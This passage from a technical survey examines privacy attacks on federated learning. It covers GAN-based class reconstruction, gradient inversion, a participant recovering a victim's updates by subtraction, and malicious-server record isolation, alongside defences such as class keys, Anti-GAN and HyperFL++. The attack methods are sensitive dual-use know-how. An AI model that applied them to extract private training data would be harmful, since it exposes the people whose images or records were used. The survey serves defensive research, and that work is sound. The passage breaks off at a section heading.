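The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. The score is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The victim can compute a score for Alice because it has her key. The attacker can run any image through the network, but without the key it can't tell whether the output means "Alice".

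Alice's key never changes, and she never shares it. In an ordinary network, the weights leading into her output serve the same purpose, but every participant downloads them.

This makes training harder, because cross-entropy needs the scores for all classes and no participant has all the keys. Sariyildiz and colleagues replace the sum over the actual classes with an average over every key that anyone might have drawn:

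$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp \langle \phi_\theta(x), \psi_c \rangle}{\mathbb{E}_{\psi}\left[\exp \langle \phi_\theta(x), \psi \rangle\right]}$$

If the keys come from a standard normal distribution, the denominator equals $\exp(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\phi_\theta(x)\rVert^2)$. The network's output always has length one, so this is a constant and drops out of the training. (The ratio can exceed one, so it is only loosely a probability.) Each participant is left with a simple objective for its $n$ images, which is to make this sum as large as possible:

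$$g_\theta(x_1, \psi_{c_1}) + \dots + g_\theta(x_n, \psi_{c_n}) - \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

Here $c_1$ is the class of the first image, $x_1$, and so on. The scores pull the output for each image towards the key of its class. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term.

The objective also makes the fake class less effective. It contains only the victim's own keys, so the victim's training no longer pushes Alice away from Eve. The attacker can still train the network to map its fakes to some other key. This may also move the network's outputs for similar photos of Alice away from her key and force the victim to correct them, but the effect is indirect.

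The drawback is that the objective also does nothing to separate Alice from other participants' classes. A participant who has photos only of Alice can satisfy it perfectly by making the network output Alice's key for every picture.

### How close a guess has to be

An attacker who knows about the defence can guess a key and train its generator to raise the score for that key. Sariyildiz and colleagues tested this attack, first giving the attacker the victim's exact key. With that key, the attack worked on both digits and faces, which shows that its later failures weren't due to a badly built generator.

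Next they gave the attacker keys at chosen distances from the true one. For two lists $u$ and $v$ of length one,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\langle u, v \rangle$$

so each distance corresponds to a score.

| Distance between guess and true key | Score of the true key against the guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The attack works on digits and faces |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Digits become unrecognisable from here |
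| 1.1 | 0.40 | Faces become unrecognisable from here |
| 1.41 | 0 | Typical distance between two random keys |

The last row follows from the formula. The entries of two random keys are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so their products mostly cancel and the score is close to zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the longest keys that Sariyildiz and colleagues tried, which have 16,384 numbers, this size is 0.008 and the distance is almost always between 1.39 and 1.44. The chance that a random guess is within 1.1 of a given key of this length is less than one in $10^{600}$.

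The attack on digits fails even with a guess as good as 0.88, probably because a meaningless pattern can match the guess better than a real digit does. Even if the network maps a real 0 exactly to its key, the 0 scores only 0.88, while some meaningless pattern might score 0.95, and the generator will then produce the pattern. The thresholds for digits and faces also come from different tests, since a separate classifier judged the digits and the researchers judged the faces by eye.

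In the last round of tests, all keys were random. Five participants trained on digits using the longest keys, and all five attacked at once. None of their generators produced a digit, and the separate classifier recognised none of the pictures.

For faces, Sariyildiz and colleagues thought that the generator had probably learned one of the real classes when keys had 128 numbers. The pictures got much worse as the keys got longer. But even at 128 numbers, a random guess comes within 1.1 of a given key only about twice in a million tries, so 1.1 can't be a safe distance for short keys. If the victim has photos of 20 people, the nearest of its 20 keys typically scores about 0.17 against a random guess. That slight match with one person's key may have been enough to guide the generator. With 16,384 numbers, the score falls to about 0.015.

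Long keys would normally need a huge last layer. Going from 128 numbers to 16,384 takes about 2.1 million weights, 20 times as many as the whole digit network of 2017. Sariyildiz and colleagues filled this layer with random weights that all participants shared and never trained. The layer therefore added no weights to learn, but it usually slowed training.

### A better way to guess

Training teaches the network to map the victim's images to the victim's keys, so a trained network's outputs contain a lot of information about those keys. Sariyildiz and colleagues argue that the attacker has no signal for guessing them better than at random, but this is true only before training starts.

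An attacker could feed the network photos of strangers and use the outputs as guesses at the victim's keys. If the output for a stranger's face is an even mix of four of those keys, it scores 0.5 against each and lies at a distance of 1.0 from each, which is close enough for the attack on faces to work. If the private class is a common one, such as horses, a single public photo of a horse might reveal most of the key. Sariyildiz and colleagues did not test this, so their results cover only an attacker who knows the scheme but guesses blindly.

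### Accuracy, and what happens when the keys become public

To measure how much the unusual objective hurts performance, Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Data | Class keys | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.6% | 74.2% |

These differences are small, but the test used data held in one place and keys that were exactly at right angles instead of independently random. The test therefore shows that the objective can train a good classifier, but not that separate participants would get one. The collaborative tests had two, three or five participants. All of them reached at least 95 per cent on the faces, but training on the digits took considerably longer than it did with pooled data.

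Participants who share a class will draw different keys for it. If two participants share a class, the network learns to map its images halfway between their two keys, where they score about 0.71 against each, still far above their score against any other key. The highest equal score an image can have against $k$ keys at right angles is $1/\sqrt{k}$, so if 100 hospitals shared a class, the score would fall to 0.1. Sariyildiz and colleagues report no problems with shared classes on digits or faces.

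This defence becomes vulnerable after training, because participants who want a classifier that recognises everyone's classes have to publish their keys. Anybody can then compute a score for Alice and try model inversion. The attacker has an advantage over an outsider because it could have saved the model from every round, which would let it train a generator against the saved versions in order. It can no longer send back fakes, so this is the passive attack, which did badly in 2017, but inversion has improved a great deal since then.

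Participants do not have to publish their keys. Those who keep them private still share a network that turns images into useful lists of numbers, and each can use it to recognise its own classes. Five offices could then train together without any of them being able to recognise another office's staff or reconstruct images of them, which would be enough if each office only wants to let in its own employees.

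### Anti-GAN: spoiled training pictures

Anti-GAN, a defence by Zhang and Luo, changes the images that the victim trains the shared model on, but not the model itself. The victim first trains a GAN on its private images, then uses it to make a spoiled version of each image. An attacker's generator should then learn to produce only spoiled images.

The spoiled pictures have to be useless to a person but still useful to a classifier. Zhang and Luo use a conditional GAN, which draws an image of whatever class the user asks for, and add a penalty to its generator's loss:

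$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obf}} = \sum_i \left(\mathrm{Var}(w_i) - v_e\right)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is a small window of the generated image, $\mathrm{Var}(w_i)$ is the variance of its pixel values, and $v_e$ is the target variance. In their tests, Zhang and Luo used windows of 4 by 4 pixels and set the target at 0.5, while real images had a variance of about 0.2, on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. A smooth patch of cheek has almost no variance, so the generator has to add speckle to reach the target, for instance by setting half of the pixels to 0.7 and the other half to −0.7.

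The rest of the loss keeps the picture useful. It is the ordinary GAN game, except that the discriminator compares features instead of images:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(C(x) \mid y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(C(G(z \mid y)) \mid y)\right)\right]$$

The label is $y$, and $C$ is the first layer of a network already trained on a large public photo collection. This layer detects simple features such as edges, which most image classifiers use. The victim trains the GAN without the penalty until it works, then adds $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{obf}}$, with $\lambda = 250$, and continues training.

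Training the shared model only on such pictures cost about 20 per cent of its accuracy in an early version. So the victim blends each real image $x$ with a generated image $x'$ of the same class:

$$\hat{x} = \mu x + (1 - \mu)x'$$

Zhang and Luo chose $\mu = 0.5$, an even blend. They used each real image only once, because known attacks on blended images compare several blends of the same original.

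### What the tests of Anti-GAN show

In a rewritten version from 2024, Zhang and Luo ran the 2017 attack with two participants, each holding half the classes. They used pictures of digits and clothing, the CIFAR-10 dataset, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos that they sorted into men and women. They compared Anti-GAN with other defences, including dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Dropout gave little protection here.

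They measured the attack's success by structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 for identical images. They had the attacker generate 10,000 pictures, compared each with all the real images of its class, and averaged the scores. They treated anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable and an accuracy loss below 5 per cent as acceptable.

| Data | Accuracy lost with Anti-GAN | Similarity with Anti-GAN | Similarity with light dropout |
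|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.6% | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Clothing | 4.9% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Celebrity faces | 3.0% | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.8% | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Each loss is given as a percentage of the original accuracy, so a fall from 90 to 81 per cent would count as a loss of 10 per cent.

Anti-GAN clearly made the attacker's pictures less like the real ones. It also did better on the digits than record-level differential privacy. With a privacy budget of 0.5, the noise added by differential privacy lowered accuracy by 6.2 per cent, and the similarity between the attacker's pictures and the real ones was still 0.45. This supports Hitaj and colleagues' prediction that record-level protection, even with a small budget, would not stop their attack.

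The threshold of 0.3 means little, though. On CIFAR-10 the similarity was 0.16 even with dropout, so by this rule the class was safe without Anti-GAN. The average similarity is low whenever the images in a class differ from one another. Even a perfect copy of one of the victim's horse photos would score low, because that photo doesn't look like the other horses. The test on faces is limited in a different way, because its classes are "male" and "female", so an attacker could recover at most a generic face.

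Zhang and Luo also tested whether the blended celebrity photos hide details such as glasses. They trained classifiers on clean photos and measured the uncertainty of the predictions. For the glasses classifier, the uncertainty was equivalent to answering with about 95 per cent confidence every time on real photos, and about 75 per cent on Anti-GAN's pictures. But a classifier trained only on clean photos will make uncertain predictions about any speckled image, whether or not the glasses are still visible.

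An attacker who knows about Anti-GAN could do much better. Half of every training picture is the real photo, made fainter, and speckle is relatively easy to remove. The attacker could run Anti-GAN on its own photos to get thousands of pairs of clean and altered pictures, train a network to recover the clean version from the altered one, and then apply that network to its generator's output. In these comparisons Zhang and Luo used the 2017 attack without this step, so the results apply to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence.

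The victim also needs enough images to train a GAN. Thousands of digit images are enough, but somebody with ten photos of Alice would struggle, and classes like hers most need protecting.

### Rebuilding or hiding the shared model

Huang, Lei and Xiang (2023), in *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning*, put the whole defence on the server. Instead of averaging the participants' parameters, the server keeps their models separate and averages the raw scores that they give:

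$$M_T(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} M^k(x)$$

Here $K$ is the number of participants and $M^k$ is the model from participant $k$. Sending out all $K$ models would be slow and would expose them, so the server trains a single new model to imitate their combined scores and sends the participants only that model. The server has no real images to train it on, so it uses a generator to make artificial images that the combined models classify confidently.

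| | Averaging | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digits, random mix | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Accuracy on digits, two per participant | 97.9% | 94.7% |
| Similarity of the attacker's pictures to real ones | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Server time per round | 0.001 seconds | 65 seconds |

Huang and colleagues also ran the attack on the face collection from 2017, with two participants. Under averaging, the reconstructions kept features such as glasses, although the researchers picked the best matches by eye. With the imitation model, the reconstructions showed almost nothing recognisable.

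They think this works because the attacker directly controls only one of the $K$ models, but one vote among $K$ is no smaller than a weight of $1/K$ in an average. A more likely explanation is that the server starts the imitation from random parameters in every round and trains it on artificial pictures that need not look like anything. The attacker then has to train against a new discriminator each round, and none of these discriminators has learned directly from a real image.

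The generator failed even though this model was 98.5 per cent accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 claim that the attack depends on the discriminator's accuracy. Limiting every value in the uploaded updates to 0.1 also stopped the attack, with far less work for the server and a model accuracy of 97 per cent. Discarding 90 per cent of each update had no effect on the attack, and Hitaj and colleagues had found much the same.

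Huang and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it, such as one with a generator that can already produce realistic faces. The defence also rules out ordinary secure aggregation, because the server must see each participant's model separately. Participants are therefore protected from each other but reveal more to the server.

Two other designs stop the attacker from copying the model. *Secure collaborative deep learning against GAN attacks in the internet of things* hides the parameters from the participants, who train by exchanging messages instead. Huang and colleagues object that it needs a trusted third party. *MP-CLF* uses matrices to disguise some of the parameters and the training data, so an attacker can't build a working discriminator. MP-CLF relies on fully connected networks, but most image classifiers are convolutional.

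Gilbert also had participants disguise their models by adding random noise before uploading them. A generator trained against a disguised model produced nothing recognisable, so the noise protects a participant from the server. It does not protect against an attacker among the other participants, because most of the noise cancels when the server averages the models, and the attacker still receives a usable discriminator.

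### Label checks and rotating participants

A server could refuse to add an output for a class that nobody can vouch for. This would block the 2017 attack as Hitaj and colleagues ran it, but not later versions. The digit network in Huang and colleagues' tests had only the ten ordinary outputs, so the attacker had to label its fakes as an existing digit, and the attack still worked. Wu and colleagues did the same with bank records. To catch this, the server would have to check that the images match their labels, which it can't do without seeing them.

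Gilbert suggests having several participants in every round and choosing different ones each time. Huang and colleagues' results give an idea of how much this helps. They varied the number of participants and the share the server selected, and counted the rounds until the attacker's pictures became recognisable.

| Share selected in each round | 10 participants | 50 participants | 100 participants | 200 participants |
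|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 77 | 393 | Failed |
| Half | 50 | 89 | 120 | Failed |
| 30% | 95 | 72 | 110 | 198 |
| 10% | 149 | 211 | 188 | 320 |

The 2018 dispute about averaging lacked this comparison, which supports both sides. Averaging weakens the attack. The attack took 77 rounds when the server selected all of 50 participants and 393 rounds with all of 100, and it failed with all or half of 200. But its success with 50 shows that the failure Wang and colleagues saw with 20 was not a general limit.

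Rotating which participants take part in each round mostly delays the attack. When the server selected 10 per cent of them, the attacker took part in about one round in ten, so it would have needed only about 15 to 32 turns to succeed. With 100 participants, selecting fewer of them even helped the attacker, because its update then had a larger weight in the average.

### Detecting the attacker

Another defence is to detect attackers from the gradients they upload and shut them out. *A Robust Adversary Detection-Deactivation Method for Metaverse-oriented Collaborative Deep Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this with little computation.

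*DeGain* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a second classifier to tell honest models from manipulated ones by their parameters. The server runs this classifier on every uploaded model before updating the shared one. On digits and the 2017 face collection, the classifier was correct in up to 90 per cent of cases, and the shared model lost almost no accuracy.

That may not be good enough for a large group. Suppose the 90 per cent applies equally to honest and hostile participants, and one participant in 100 is an attacker. In a typical round, the server would flag the attacker and about ten honest participants. It could wait for repeated alarms before excluding anyone, but that would leave little time to stop an attacker who succeeds within 20 rounds.

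Detection also works only if the attacker sends something unusual. Wu and colleagues consider their attack hard to detect because the attacker behaves like a normal participant, and they kept the share of false labels small. An attacker who knows the server is checking could train its own copy of the detector and adjust its uploads until they pass. A passive attacker doesn't need to do this because its uploads are already genuine.

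## 2019 onwards: recovering individual images from gradients

The GAN attack generates a picture of a class, and even a very good picture of Alice needn't match any photo the victim has. Other researchers tried to recover the photos themselves by working backwards from a participant's update to the images that produced it. This requires more access than the GAN attack, because the attacker has to see the update or be able to calculate it.

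### A generator on the server

Wang and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2018. After failing to repeat the GAN attack under federated averaging, they moved the generator from a participant to the server, which receives every participant's update separately. They aimed to learn what the victim's examples of a class look like, as opposed to everyone else's.

In each round, the server copies the shared model and adds only the victim's update to the copy. It then replaces the last layer with three outputs, so that the copy can serve as a discriminator with three tasks:

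- tell real images from generated ones;
- sort images into classes, as the shared model does;
- tell the victim's images from those of other participants.

The generator takes a class and an identity as well as random numbers, so the attacker can produce an image of a 3 that resembles the victim's.

To train the discriminator, the server needs real images. For the real-or-generated task it can use the test images that it keeps anyway to check the shared model. For the identity task it would need images from the victim and from the others, which it doesn't have, so it makes stand-ins called client representatives. It starts with noise, calculates the update that training on this noise would cause, and adjusts the pixels until that update matches the one the participant sent:

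$$\min_X \; \lVert u_k - u(X) \rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(X)$$

Here $u_k$ is the update from participant $k$ and $u(X)$ is the update that the stand-ins $X$ would produce. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the last term favours smooth pictures over speckled ones.

In the test on digits, ten participants each had 100 images from three classes, and only the victim's digits were tilted. The generator produced tilted digits. In the test on faces, the victim had photos of two people wearing glasses, while other participants had photos of the same two people without them. The generator produced images of both people with glasses, and its images of people who weren't in the victim's photos were badly distorted.

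This is a leak by Melis and colleagues' standard, since the attacker learns something about the victim's images that isn't true of the class. The evidence is thin, though. It consists of a few pictures that the researchers judged by eye, plus the inception scores, which don't measure resemblance to the victim's photos. In the active version, the server sends the victim a separate copy of the model that nobody else trains. The discriminator then learns from the victim's data alone, and the server no longer needs the stand-ins.

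### From a gradient back to an image

For Wang and colleagues, matching updates was only a way to train the discriminator. In gradient inversion, it is the whole attack.

In the simplest case, the network's first layer connects every pixel to every neuron, the victim trains on one image, and the attacker can calculate that image directly instead of searching for it. The slope for each weight leading into a neuron is the neuron's own slope multiplied by the pixel at the other end. The neuron also has a constant, called a bias, whose slope equals the neuron's own slope. Dividing the weight's slope by the bias's slope therefore gives the pixel. If two pixels are 0.2 and 0.8 and the neuron's slope is 0.5, the weights have slopes of 0.1 and 0.4, and dividing both by 0.5 recovers the pixels.

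With two images in the batch, the participant adds their slopes together before sharing them. If the first image has pixels of 0.2 and 0.8, the second has pixels of 0.6 and 0.4, and both have the same neuron slope, the division gives 0.4 and 0.6, which is the average of the two images. Most image classifiers also start with a convolutional layer, where this division doesn't work.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, searched for the image instead. The attacker starts with random pixels and a random label, computes the gradient that they produce on the shared model, and compares it with the observed gradient $g$. It then changes the pixels and the label to bring the two closer together:

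$$\min_{x,\,y} \; \lVert \nabla_w L(x, y) - g \rVert^2$$

Zhu and colleagues report that the recovered images were accurate to the pixel and that the method also recovered text word for word. They write that people had previously believed gradients were safe to share.

Gradient inversion has to match a whole list of numbers, one for each parameter, whereas model inversion only needs a high score. The small digit network of 2017 has 105,707 parameters and its images have 784 pixels each, so a single image has to satisfy far more conditions than it has unknowns. At 135 images per batch, the unknown pixels outnumber the parameters, but in practice the search usually gets stuck at much smaller batches. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2019 attack worked on at most eight small images at a time, and only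 on simple networks.

### Why the attacker needs to know what photos look like

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues changed both the comparison and the search. Huang and colleagues give their objective as

$$\min_x \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(x, y),\, g \rangle}{\lVert \nabla_w L(x, y) \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Ignoring length is useful because a gradient gets shorter as the model learns to classify the image, while its direction still carries information about what the image shows.

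Total variation is an image prior, an assumption about what images usually look like. The prior helps because several images can produce nearly the same gradient, and most of them are noise. Photos tend to have smooth areas such as skies and cheeks, so the prior steers the search towards images that could be photos. With these changes, the attack recovered a single large photo from ImageNet, a standard collection of web images, or small images from batches of up to 100.

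A stronger prior gives better-looking pictures, but they may no longer come from the victim's data. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that searches only among the images a trained generator can produce. They replaced the victim's gradient with random noise and still got a convincing picture of the right class, as long as the attacker knew the label. The label and the generator had supplied nearly everything, so such a picture is again a class representative and doesn't show what was in the victim's own photo.

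### What a participant can work out by subtraction

A server that follows the protocol receives everything it needs for this attack. An ordinary participant doesn't see the others' updates, but it can recover some of that information by comparing two successive versions of the model.

Suppose everyone takes one training step per round with a learning rate of 0.1, and the server gives all gradients equal weight. If a parameter falls from 1.00 to 0.97, the average gradient for it was 0.03 divided by 0.1, or 0.3. With $N$ participants, the others' gradients then add up to

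$$\sum_{k \neq \text{attacker}} g_k = N\bar{g} - g_{\text{attacker}}$$

If two participants' gradients for a parameter average 0.3 and the attacker's own gradient was 0.1, the victim's gradient was 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. The attacker can repeat this for every parameter and then run gradient inversion as if it were the server.

With ten participants, the same calculation gives 10 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 2.9. That is the total for the other nine, and it could come from nine gradients of about 0.32 or from one of 2.9 and eight of zero. The attacker can still try to invert the total, but this is like inverting one large batch. If each of the nine trained on 16 images, the batch has 144, more than the 100 that the 2020 attack could handle. Even a successful reconstruction wouldn't show which of the nine had the image.

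Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this subtraction. It leaves the server slightly worse off than the participants, because the server receives only the total, while each participant can subtract its own contribution from it. Huang and colleagues point out that a curious participant can attack the returned model even when encryption hides the updates from the server.

They didn't run the attack from a participant's position. Neither did Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, who say only that it would work the same way with more gradients mixed together. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own gradients from the total and try to invert the other's. In groups of five or ten, the threat depends on how well inversion works on large mixed batches, unless the attacker can also poison the training to make the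 victim's gradients stand out.

In the 2015 protocol, an attacker who downloaded the whole model just before and just after the victim's turn would get the victim's upload by subtracting the first copy from the second, however many others took part. But that upload combines the updates from a whole epoch of training, which makes it much harder to invert than a single gradient.

### Training without a server

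Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant trains for a step, sends its new parameters directly to a few others, called its neighbours, and averages what it receives with its own. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, found that removing the server reduces privacy, because every participant sees its neighbours' updates individually. Supporters often say that it improves privacy, because no central party sees everyone's updates.

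A neighbour receives the victim's parameters after the training step. To get the gradient, it also has to know the parameters from before the step, which differ from participant to participant. Pasquini and colleagues describe three situations in which the attacker knows them exactly:

- in the first round, if everyone starts from the same model;
- at the end of training, when all the models have become equal;
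- in any round, if the attacker is connected to all of the victim's neighbours.

In the last situation, the attacker can repeat the victim's averaging. Suppose the victim's only neighbours are the attacker and one other participant, who is also connected to the attacker. In the previous round, the three of them sent out values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 for some parameter. The victim averaged these, so it started the new round at 1.3. If it now sends 1.25 and the learning rate is 0.1, its gradient was the drop of 0.05 divided by 0.1, or 0.5.

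With this method, Pasquini and colleagues recovered images from a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures. Existing systems generally let participants choose whom to connect to, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on chance for a suitable position in the network.

Having fewer connections doesn't solve the problem. In a chain of five participants, the second participant's update makes up half of the first's average, while the fifth's reaches the first at only 1/54 of its strength. Each model therefore depends mostly on the data of its owner and the nearest neighbours, which makes it easier to tell whether a particular image was in the owner's training data. More connections spread everyone's influence more evenly, but they also let each participant see more of the others' updates. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that only a network in which everyone connects to everyone, with resource-intensive protection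 for the averaging, would be as private as ordinary federated learning.

### What makes inversion fail

Early successes depended on information that a real attacker might not have. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network by their mean and variance over the current batch. Each image's gradient then depends on the other images in the batch, and the attacker needs these means and variances to reproduce the gradient. Huang and colleagues noticed that the published code for the 2020 attack gave the attacker these statistics, although participants don't have to share them. When the attacker had to estimate them, it recovered small images less clearly and could not recover a large photo.

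The 2020 attack also assumed that the attacker knows the labels. This is reasonable for a single image, because the slope of the loss with respect to the raw score is negative only for the correct class. In a batch, the gradient can show which classes are present but not how many images belong to each, and a batch of 16 images from ten classes always has repeats.

Even with all this information, larger batches made the reconstructions worse. Huang and colleagues measured the results on CIFAR-10 with LPIPS, which compares the features that a separate network detects in two images. Identical images have an LPIPS of zero.

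| Images in the batch | Average distance | Distance for the best reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The best reconstruction from a batch of 32 was slightly closer to its original than the average reconstruction from a batch of one. A poor average therefore doesn't protect the person whose photo is reconstructed best. The attack also needed little computation, an estimated quarter of an hour on one graphics card for a batch of 128 small images.

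Image size also affects the reconstruction error. Guo and colleagues derive a limit on this error that grows with the square root of the number of pixels in the whole batch. A typical ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, so this part of the limit is seven times as large. Their proof assumes that the function minimized in the search has only one minimum, which isn't true for deep networks, but their experiments show the same trend.

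They also compared batches of four images with different numbers of shared labels. The reconstructions' structural similarity to the originals fell from 0.74 when all the labels differed to 0.41 when all four were the same, because images of one class produce similar gradients, which are hard to separate. A participant who has only photos of Alice gives them all the same label, so they are a poor target for gradient inversion, even though they are the ideal victim of the GAN attack.

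### Several training steps before each upload

Under federated averaging, the attacker normally sees only the total change from many training steps and has to simulate those steps. Guo and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with five epochs of local training and batches of 16.

| What the attacker does | Similarity to the real images |
|---|---|
| Simulates the training with the correct settings | 0.53 |
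| Simulates it with wrong settings | 0.35 |
| Treats the whole change as one gradient | 0.13 |

An attacker who is a participant has an advantage over an outsider because the participants usually agree on the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The attacker still doesn't know how the victim's images were divided into batches.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested a more realistic case. Nine simulated hospitals trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the batch normalisation values changed during training, as they normally would. Earlier attacks failed under these conditions, so the researchers built a stronger one that estimates how the values change. They started each reconstruction from the average of many public X-rays.

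That starting picture already had a similarity of 0.37 to one of the private X-rays, because chests look alike. So a reconstruction counted as a leak only if it was closer to the original than the starting picture was. By this measure, the only hospital that leaked was an artificial case with a single image and a single training step. The next smallest hospitals, with eight images each, didn't leak.

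In later rounds, the attack on the other hospitals produced class representatives, which looked like real X-rays but didn't match any image in the training data. Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't consider these a significant breach, and Melis and colleagues argued much the same about the GAN attack.

The two groups disagree about when in training an attack works best. Guo and colleagues got worse results on trained models, which they attribute to trained models producing more similar gradients. Hatamizadeh and colleagues got clearer images late in training. Their network was pretrained on other photos and their attack used the batch normalisation values, so either difference could be the reason. Until somebody tests the two conditions side by side, neither early nor late rounds look safe.

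### The state of the attacks in 2025 and 2026

Guo and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and concluded that a server that follows the rules poses limited danger. Attacks that search for pixels need no special conditions but perform poorly. Attacks with generators need either a generator trained on similar data or a network that contains the sigmoid function, which few current models use. When participants fine-tuned only a small set of parameters added to a large existing model, the attackers recovered small images but not large ones.

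That may be too reassuring, because the pixel search they tested was the attack from 2020. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes newer attacks. Some combine information from several rounds, and the quality of their ImageNet reconstructions drops sharply only beyond 256 images per batch. Others calculate the inputs exactly for batches of up to 200, provided each input has more numbers than the batch has examples. Images easily meet this condition.

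A malicious server can do far more, because it chooses the model that the victim trains on. In one test by Guo and colleagues, a server that had inserted an extra layer recovered at least 60 of 64 images exactly from a single batch, although participants could notice the layer. Diana and colleagues avoid the extra layer by having the server set the parameters so that each neuron responds to a different share of the records. The server then compares neurons to isolate one record at a time, and the attacker can check mathematically which results are real.

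The attack recovered all 2,048 income records of one participant in 11 rounds, compared with 20 for the best earlier method. The participant trained on all its records in a single step, which suits the attack. An ordinary participant in federated learning can't carry out this attack because it doesn't control what the server sends to the others.

### Defences against gradient inversion

Record-level differential privacy is much better suited to defending against this attack than against the GAN attack, because it limits how much an update can depend on any one image. However, it reduces the model's accuracy, and most other defences try to provide similar protection while losing less accuracy.

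Zhu and colleagues proposed pruning, which sets the smallest values in the gradient to zero. They found that discarding more than 70 per cent of the values made the images unrecognisable. Using the stronger attack from 2020, Huang and colleagues could still recognise images with 90 per cent discarded. They estimate that safety would require discarding 99.9 per cent, which cut the model's accuracy from 93.4 to 83.6 per cent. So uploading only 10 per cent of the values, as participants often did in the 2015 protocol, is a weak defence by itself.

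Combining defences worked better. Huang and colleagues had participants blend each image with three others, flip the signs of random pixels, and then discard 90 per cent of the gradient. With batches of 32 images, the reconstructions were almost unrecognisable, but the model's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points.

In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) propose NODE, a defense that adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient. The noisy gradient always has the same cosine similarity to the true one. If that similarity is 0.2, for instance, the noise is about 4.9 times as long as the gradient. Because none of the noise points along the gradient, each step still makes as much progress in the right direction as it would without noise. They tested five attacks on CIFAR-10.

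| Defence | Accuracy | Average similarity over five attacks | Similarity for the strongest attack on the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Discard 90% of the gradient | 89.7% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary noise, stronger setting | 85.1% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| NODE, cosine similarity 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The networks in this test used the sigmoid function, which makes them unusually easy to invert. The strongest attack in the table failed when Guo and colleagues tried it on other networks. The test is therefore hard for the defences, but the undefended figure of 0.99 overstates the risk to a typical modern network.

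Ren and Zhang also argue that NODE gives the same differential privacy as ordinary noise, but the method as they describe it can't. With a cosine similarity of 0.2, the noisy gradient is always exactly five times as long as the true one, so anyone who sees it can calculate the true length. Adding a single image to the batch normally changes that length, and under differential privacy an attacker can't detect such a change with certainty. NODE may still stop the known attacks, but it has no guarantee against new ones.

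It probably wouldn't stop the GAN attack either, because the shared model still learns to recognise Alice.

In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), four of whom also co-wrote the 2025 review, present HyperFL++, which changes what participants share. Each participant keeps its last layer and a private list of numbers to itself. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns this list into the parameters of the remaining layers. The server averages only the hypernetworks. To invert an update, the server would have to guess the private list and the last layer as well as the image.

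They ran the 2020 attack on one image at a time, the easiest case for an attacker.

| Method | Similarity, CIFAR-10 | Similarity, handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Averaging with differential privacy | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| HyperFL++ | 0.28 | 0.23 |

With 20 participants, differential privacy reduced the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70 to 29 per cent. HyperFL++ was more accurate than ordinary averaging in most of the tests. Part of that advantage is unrelated to privacy, because the participants had different mixes of classes and a private last layer lets each of them specialise in its own mix.

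The private last layer might also hinder the GAN attack, though nobody has tested this. Like Sariyildiz and colleagues' class keys, it would prevent an attacker who has no photos of Alice from getting the score for her. It might also fail in the same way if the attacker found a public photo of her.

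## 2023 to 2026: participants that use stronger generators or poison training

Most gradient inversion attacks assume that the attacker is on the server, which sees each participant's update separately. From 2023, several groups returned to attacks by a participant, with better tools than Hitaj and colleagues had in 2017. Some gave the attacker a generator that could already produce faces. Others had the attacker poison the training so that the shared model would reveal more about other participants' images.

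### A generator that can already draw faces

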